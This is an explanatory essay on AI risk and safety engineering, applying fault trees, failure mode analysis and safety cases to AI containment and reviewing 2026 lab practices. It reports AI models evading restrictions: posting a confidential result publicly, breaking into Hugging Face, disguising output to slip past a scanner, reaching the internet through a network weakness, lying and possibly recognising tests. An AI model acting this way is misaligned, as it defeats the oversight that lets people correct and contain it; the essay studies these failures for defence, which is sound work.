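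*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) makes a related case for adapting society to AI as well as restricting what AI can do. Offline backups, hospitals that can work without a network, and fast vaccine production would all limit the damage from many different failures, including some that nobody has predicted. Suppose each release has a 2% chance of causing a very serious failure, and half of those failures would be irreversible. The risk of an irreversible failure is then 1% per release, as before, and the chance of avoiding one over 100 releases is 37%. If better preparation made only a quarter of the failures irreversible, that chance would rise to 61%, even though failures were just as common.

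Resilience works less well against an opponent. Backups help after an accident, but an AI that wanted to prevent recovery could attack the backups, or wait until people depended on it too much to switch it off. Carlsmith's proposal to keep the world strong relative to any single AI is a form of resilience meant for that case. So people who disagree about the danger could still support some of the same measures.

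### What the disagreement depends on

The question with the most evidence so far is whether AI capabilities grow continuously. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* argues that developers never needed the methods that worked on GPT-3 to work on GPT-5.4. It says they only needed to handle the change from one model to the next, and that no sharp gain in capability had interrupted this, even though AI was already heavily used in AI research. Commenters replied that not every step had gone well, since OpenAI's o3 model often lied. They added that people were still directing most of the research, and that a jump might come only when they stopped. People's role is already changing if METR is right that AI now makes research at Anthropic move almost twice as fast.

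Christiano may be less confident than he was that change will be gradual. One commenter reported that he now gives a 40% chance to a slow takeoff, which he defines as the economy doubling over four years before it first doubles within one year. A faster change in the economy would leave less time to learn from each model, though it would not prove that capabilities jump.

An AI failure can be irreversible even if the AI could not defeat humanity. During an internal OpenAI test in 2026, a model got around its restrictions and posted on a public website a research result that it had been told to share only inside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries in the same contest built on it. The harm was trivial, but pausing the model could not undo it. Publishing a dangerous biological method would be just as hard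 to reverse. Irreversible losses can range from negligible to total, and most of the dispute is about whether AI could cause losses near the top of that range before people have learned to prevent them.

It is still unclear whether small failures resemble large ones. OpenAI used the failures from that limited deployment to write new tests, and found that models that improved on them also behaved more safely in use. New safeguards caught considerably more misconduct when OpenAI replayed the earlier situations, and what they missed was minor. OpenAI published these results on July 20, just as it was discovering that other models under test had broken into Hugging Face. The lessons were relevant, but OpenAI had not yet applied them to the tests of those other models.

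The Hugging Face break-in might be the kind of early warning that Christiano expects, since people could recognise and study the models' behaviour. Yudkowsky could answer that these models left their reasoning visible, and that a system able to cause an irreversible failure might not. OpenAI's comparisons of tests with later use can show how well lessons carry over from one chat model to its successor, but no such record exists for failures that only a much more powerful system could cause.

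## Safety arguments made before any failure has occurred

AI developers have no record of the failures that only a much more powerful system could cause. Aircraft and nuclear engineers face a similar problem, because they have to decide whether a design is safe before it has carried a passenger or generated any power. They write down how the design could fail, what would prevent or contain each failure, and why they expect those safeguards to work. A regulator reviews the argument before the machine goes into service.

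### Accidents that have never happened

Testing cannot show that an aircraft system fails catastrophically less than once in a billion hours, so certification relies heavily on the design. Engineers set a target for each function based on how bad its loss would be. For the worst failures, American and European rules require both a very low calculated probability and a design in which no single failure can cause the catastrophe. An engineer can look for single failures by studying the drawings before one happens.

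Nuclear regulators traditionally start from a list of imagined accidents and require the designer to show that the plant would survive each one. The list includes a sudden break in the largest pipe that carries cooling water to the reactor. No commercial plant has ever had such a break, but designers still have to show that the emergency pumps would keep the fuel cool enough.

Since the 1970s, engineers have also estimated how likely each chain of failures is. The first large study of this kind, led by Norman Rasmussen for the American government, came out in 1975. It found that small leaks and ordinary equipment faults contributed more to the risk of a meltdown than a break in the largest pipe. Four years later, the accident at Three Mile Island began with a minor fault and a stuck valve that let cooling water escape. The study had identified this kind of accident, but the plant's operators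 had not prepared for it.

An invented example shows how the main methods work. A company tests an AI model on computers that should have no connection to the internet. To prevent the model from reaching outside systems without permission, the company uses a filter that blocks outgoing connections and a monitor that stops the run if the model tries to make one. Both use a list of the few runs that are allowed to go online.

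### Failure mode analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis, which the US military formalised in 1949, engineers take each part of a system and ask how it could fail, what would happen next, and what would limit the damage.

| Part | How it could fail | Effect | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Lets a forbidden connection through | The model can reach outside systems | The monitor stops the run |
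| Monitor | Misses an attempt to connect | Nobody learns of the attempt | The filter blocks the connection |
| List of permitted runs | Includes a run by mistake | The filter opens and the monitor ignores the connection | Nothing |

In the last row, a single failure defeats both barriers. Engineers will find it only if they count the list as a part, and they could easily leave the list out because it is just a file. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare similarly tested their programs more carefully than the data they sent to those programs.

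Many teams rank the rows by scoring severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplying the scores. This can put problems in the wrong order. A catastrophic but unlikely fault with scores of 10, 1 and 4 gets 40 points, while a moderate fault with three scores of 4 gets 64. The table also treats failures one at a time, so it provides little information about what happens when two occur together.

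### Fault trees and shared causes

A fault tree starts with a possible accident, written at the top, and works backwards to the events that could cause it. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed the method in the early 1960s to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. If either of two events would be enough to cause the accident, engineers join them with an "or", and the probabilities roughly add when they are small. If both must happen, the join is an "and", and the probabilities multiply, provided the events are independent.

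In the example, the filter and the monitor must both fail. Suppose each fails once in every 1,000 attempts the model makes to connect. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail on the same attempt is:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

That is once in a million attempts. If the model makes 10,000 attempts a year, it will get out about once a century.

Now suppose that 5% of each barrier's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a wrong entry on the list. The shared cause defeats both barriers with probability 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005. The remaining 95% of failures coincide by chance with probability 0.00095², or about 0.0000009. The total is about 0.000051, or once in 20,000 attempts, so the model now gets out about every two years.

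Adding another barrier hardly helps if the same cause would disable that one too.

| Barriers | All failures independent | 5% of failures shared by every barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in a million | about 1 in 20,000 |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | about 1 in 20,000 |

A company whose two barriers rely on the same list would do better to remove that list than to buy a third barrier that also relies on it.

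Independence is the hardest claim in such an argument to support, because it means that no shared cause of failure exists, even in places the system diagram leaves out. The DC-10 airliner had three hydraulic systems so that it could lose one or two and still fly. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 burst over Iowa, fragments cut the lines of all three systems, and 112 people died in the crash landing. The manufacturer had considered the loss of all three so unlikely that the crew had no procedure for it. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power, and the tsunami that followed flooded nearly all the backup generators. Finding these weaknesses in advance required checking where the hydraulic lines ran and how high the water could rise, because counting the hydraulic systems or generators would not have revealed them.

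Testing is a poor way to confirm independence, as it is with separately written programs. To keep joint failures to about two in a million, the company would need to hold the shared portion to 0.1% of each barrier's failures. By the rule of three, it would have to observe 3,000 filter failures, none of them shared with the monitor, to show this. At one failure per 1,000 attempts, that takes three million attempts, as many as it would take to measure the joint failure rate directly to the same standard.

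Unlike pipes and generators, an AI model can search for a way past its safeguards. OpenAI described a model that, when a scanner blocked part of its work, disguised what it was sending so that the scanner no longer recognised it. A model that can get past a filter may also be able to avoid alerting a monitor, so the two safeguards would tend to fail together. A rate measured on earlier attempts is also a poor guide to the next one if the model is trying something new.

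### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that both methods overlook accidents in which every part works as designed. NASA probably lost the Mars Polar Lander this way in 1999. The sensors and software worked as specified, but the sensors registered a jolt as the legs unfolded, and the software treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground.

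Leveson's method, system-theoretic process analysis, treats safety as a problem of control. Engineers name the losses they want to prevent, then draw a diagram of who or what controls each process and what information comes back. For every control action, they ask whether it could cause harm if someone:

- fails to take it when it is needed
- takes it when it is dangerous
- takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order
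- ends it too soon or continues it for too long

They then look for reasons why a sensible person or a working program might do so.

In the example, the most important control action is stopping the run. A responder might receive a correct alert and let the run continue because everyone believes the filter makes escape impossible. Someone might stop the run only after two hours, when the model has already reached another company's computers. Or managers might restart it before anyone has closed the route the model used. None of these mistakes would appear in the earlier table, because the filter, the monitor and the alert might all have worked. OpenAI made two similar mistakes before the Hugging Face break-in. Responders let a run continue in June, and leaders restarted the evaluations in July.

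The method does not produce probabilities, which Leveson thinks are mostly guesses for software and human decisions. Her view is reasonable, but without probabilities a company has a long list of scenarios and no obvious way to decide which to fix first. A fault tree shows that a shared list matters more than a third barrier, even if its numbers are rough. It makes sense to use both methods because they tend to miss different things.

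### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British nuclear regulation formally introduced the idea in 1965, and other industries followed. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that AI developers should likewise be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or release.

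A safety case has a main claim that specifies the system, its use and the period covered. For example, a company might claim that offering a model to paying customers as a programming agent for six months does not create an unacceptable risk of serious harm. Somebody has to define "unacceptable" before the work begins, or the people writing the case can adjust the definition to fit the results. Smaller claims support the main one, and each needs evidence, an argument for why the evidence supports the claim, and an answer to the best rebuttal anyone can find.

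| Claim | Evidence | Argument | Possible rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot carry out a major cyberattack | Skilled testers failed to make it do so, with refusals off and many attempts | Customers are unlikely to get much more out of it than the testers did | Someone may find a better technique after release |
| Safeguards would stop serious misbehaviour | A separate team attacked the safeguards and recorded what got through | The agent would have to defeat limits on its access and a monitor | Both may rely on the same assumption |
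| The agent rarely tries to get around restrictions | It behaved well in replayed sessions and limited staff use | Customers will give it similar work | It may have recognised the tests |
| The company could withdraw it in time | Staff stopped a trial system within minutes in drills | Serious harm would take longer than that to develop | Some harm may be done in the first minute |

Developers leave the argument column blank more often than any other. For a result such as "no escapes in 10,000 trials", they should use it to explain why customers' use will resemble the trials, an explanation that is easier to dispute than the count of escapes.

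The table also shows which discoveries should prompt a review of the decision. If a user makes the agent do something the testers could not, the first claim loses most of its support even if nobody is hurt.

### When a safety case becomes paperwork

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked and touched a pipe carrying very hot air. BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence a few years earlier.

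The Nimrod Review, which the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave published in 2009, found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft. The analysis was meant to replace trust in the aircraft's good record, but the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the document as paperwork to complete. BAE left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

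*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) warns that AI developers could fall into what safety engineers call "paper safety", because their safety cases depart from established practice. Traditionally, authors begin a safety case when they begin the design and revise it until the system is retired. AI developers mostly write theirs to justify releasing a finished model. In effect, they argue that the model is safe because nobody has found a problem with it. Aircraft engines, by contrast, are safe because of many decisions that engineers made while designing them, and a test such as firing birds into a running engine is only one step in the argument.

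Feakins and colleagues also find flaws in how safety cases are built. One published template offers evidence that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but no argument connecting that evidence to the claim. Another proposal would split the case into parts, with a separate one for the first phase of training, even though choices made in one phase affect the others. They also object to a suggestion that arguments about an organisation's culture matter mainly for weak systems, since a careful organisation seems more necessary when the system is powerful and hard to understand.

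Their most general criticism concerns the reason for using safety cases. Papers on AI safety cases usually cite the method's success in nuclear power and aviation. That success is not evidence about AI developers' own documents if the developers borrow the name and leave out the techniques.

This is a fair criticism, but AI developers will find the advice harder to follow than aircraft engineers do. Nobody can calculate how a change in training data will affect a model's honesty the way an engineer can calculate how a thicker blade changes an engine's strength, so developers have to rely more on testing the finished model. They can still record which hazards they considered before training, what they changed as a result, and what they decided not to build.

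Feakins and colleagues discuss a different objection from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The danger is real, because people who have to write a document showing that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development. This answers the objection only if someone has the job of looking for evidence that the system is unsafe.

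### What OpenAI adopted in 2026

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest model it planned to release. It was also holding back its largest planned training run while it strengthened safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The company could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of a model at that level, whether or not the company intends to release it.

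On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the suspicion that Astra, with the right tools, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI slowed work on Astra, which had not been involved in the Hugging Face break-in, because of what the model might be able to do, as an engineer would with a reactor design that has a newly discovered weakness. But it did so only after another model had broken into a real company. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* adds that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of its concerns were still theoretical.

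On September 28, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI set out guidelines for the documents it thinks developers should have to produce before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are difficult to make "as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power" because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody could see at the previous level.

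卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a summary for Chinese investors, describes how a safety case is reviewed. After a team writes its case, another staff member looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent report with a separate estimate of the risk. The team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. Leaders' performance reviews take account of the safety case and of how they handle incidents. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If someone finds a flaw that could invalidate the case, the company should be ready to pause every run that depends on that case.

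These rules answer some of the criticisms. They apply during training, and the dissent report gives somebody the job that Greenblatt's objection calls for. Each leader has a veto, so one who is worried does not have to persuade the others. But the dissenter and the leaders all work for a company that loses money when a run stops. OpenAI was also still putting the guidelines into effect when it published them, so they partly describe plans rather than existing practice.

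On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training found a weakness in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but about two and a half hours passed before OpenAI stopped the run. The company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent layers of blocking.

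In terms of the invented example, the filter failed, the monitor worked, and the control action came late. OpenAI has since made the stop automatic when monitoring detects that a research model has reached the internet. A central system can also cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

In late September, OpenAI also scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to release in October, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *OpenAI Canceled a Model That Didn't Quite Meet Its Own Bar* (2026). Reuters reported that the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests. Unlike with the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI acted on internal evidence before any customer had complained.

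### Different defences at each stage

The document OpenAI published in November describes four kinds of protection: training meant to make the model behave as intended, containment that limits what it can reach, other safeguards that block dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring that detects what gets through. A safety review of the model and its safeguards comes before each move to wider use.

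| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and tests in sealed environments | Containment and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work | The model's own alignment, automatic classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers use it | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation of misuse |

OpenAI keeps the model contained during research because it does not think it can rely on alignment alone. When staff begin using the model for real work, they give it access to the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. The review before this use therefore has to justify removing a barrier, and it has to rely more on the evidence about alignment. Monitoring is a main protection both during research and in real work, so a fault in it would weaken protection in both.

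Outsiders now examine some of these arguments. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as OpenAI's first assessors. The assessment protocols include secure work on OpenAI's premises, a way to settle disputes, disclosure of conflicts of interest and rules for publication.

A month earlier, three former OpenAI safety employees had feared that such work might end. OpenAI had dismissed them over alleged mishandling of sensitive information, which they deny. One of them had co-led the company's safety case programme. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, asked the company's oversight bodies to keep the outside assessors and let staff speak openly with them. METR's inclusion on the November list suggests that OpenAI kept at least part of the commitment.

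David Robinson, another former employee, doubts that OpenAI has changed enough. Robinson, who says he led the writing of the company's safety reports for major launches, resigned in the autumn. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his view that trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as systems become more capable. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, reports that he wants new models to have layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. But the culture Robinson describes matches an account in The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), in which executives set aside two employees' warnings to keep to release dates.

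### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found in an early comparison that the three leading companies' policies all set conditions for halting development or deployment if safeguards proved inadequate, and planned evaluations during training and before and after release. Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included safety cases in their frameworks.

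OpenAI and Anthropic have used safety cases differently. Four days before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic published a 186-page report and said that its most capable models would not need a pause if the company followed the safeguards in it. Axios saw this as a role reversal, since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public. Anthropic's position fits the purpose of a safety case, which is to let a company continue when the argument is good enough.

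However, when Anthropic published the report, nobody at the company had yet noticed the false tip to the Philadelphia police in its logs. The tip does not refute an argument about Anthropic's most capable models, but it shows that the company wrote a long and careful report without knowing relevant facts about how its models behaved in tests.

Under the September 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached certain dangerous capability levels. It also reviews one before large-scale internal use of a model that could greatly speed up AI research. These reviews cover some of the period before release, but they start later than OpenAI's guidelines for training.

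### What the law requires beforehand

American state laws require developers to describe their precautions in advance, but let them decide whether to release a model. California's law has been in force since January 2026. According to TensorFeed, the law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

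New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers (November 2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. In July 2026, the law firm Morrison Foerster described the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

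An airline cannot fly a new type of aircraft until a regulator has certified it, and a nuclear plant needs a licence before it can operate. None of the duties above requires this kind of approval in advance. Audits come closest because, before anything has gone wrong, an auditor can ask whether anyone reads the test logs. A deadline for reporting an incident helps only after somebody has noticed the incident.

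Frameworks written to satisfy the law can also leave out the riskiest period. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules. The framework applies to released models, but covers internal use only in some cases. This gap matters because an internal research model carried out most of the July break-in. OpenAI has since called for mandatory national safety rules and backed Californian bills on independent assessment and standards for auditors.

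### The cost of waiting

A safety case takes time to write and may end in a decision to stop. OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). Monitoring is a burden even without a long pause, because another program has to examine everything the model does and will sometimes interrupt useful work. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of its safeguards for long-running models cautious and later adjusted it to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

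Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on who pays for a failure. Suppose two months of extra safety work would cost a company $2 billion in lost profit and reduce the chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.5%. If the disaster would cost the world $1 trillion, the work prevents an expected loss of $5 billion. But a company worth $100 billion cannot lose more than that, so its own expected saving is at most $500 million. Releasing early would therefore benefit the company at everyone else's expense.

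Delay also costs users. If the model would bring them benefits worth $3 billion a month, a two-month delay costs $8 billion in total, and on these numbers society is better off with the earlier release. The result depends most on how much the extra work reduces the risk, which is also the number people know least about.

If one company waits and its rivals do not, the delay may add little safety. OpenAI has therefore proposed shared thresholds at which every leading developer would have to show that its safeguards are adequate before going further. It wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but has not specified where the threshold should be or how a company would pass.

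### Arguments that are confidently wrong

Supporters of learning by experience can object that a safety argument without failure data is only a theory, and that writing it down neatly may make people trust it too much. NASA's managers put the shuttle's risk of catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000, and the DC-10's designers relied on three hydraulic systems for redundancy. OpenAI's evaluations missed failures that appeared as soon as its staff used a long-running model for real work.

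Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg put this objection into numbers in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). The probability of a failure has to include the chance that the argument itself contains a mistake:

P(failure) = P(mistake) × P(failure if there is a mistake) + P(no mistake) × P(failure if there is none)

Suppose a fault tree gives a risk of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that it omits something important and the true risk is one in 1,000. The total risk is then 0.01 × 0.001 + 0.99 × 0.000001, or about 11 in a million. About 10 of those 11 come from the possibility that the tree is wrong. Reducing the one-in-a-million figure would hardly change the total, so the company should spend its effort looking for mistakes in the tree.

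One mistake can also undermine several claims that appear separate. In the safety case for the programming agent, if the model can recognise when it is being tested, that could undermine the evidence that it lacks dangerous skills, that the safeguards work, and that it rarely misbehaves. If there is a 5% chance that the model can fool all these tests, the company should have no more than 95% confidence in the whole case, however many tests it adds. Losing the ability to monitor the model would be just as damaging, and Korbak and colleagues warn that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

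The objection is strongest against a case that nobody revisits. A good case includes predictions about small failures, and checking them can show that the case is wrong before a large failure occurs. The fault tree with the filter and the monitor assumes that 5% of filter failures also disable the monitor. After 100 filter failures, the company should have seen about five that also disabled the monitor. If it has seen 20, the assumption is wrong and the risk is about four times what the tree showed. The American nuclear regulator does something similar when it puts real equipment failures into its risk models to estimate how close a plant came to core damage.

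This kind of learning needs a model that fails in small ways first and a company that records the failures. It would not reveal a cause that leaves both barriers working normally until it disables them together, as the burst engine did to the DC-10's hydraulics. To find such causes, engineers still have to examine the design, for example by tracing the hydraulic lines through the tail and asking what could cut all of them.
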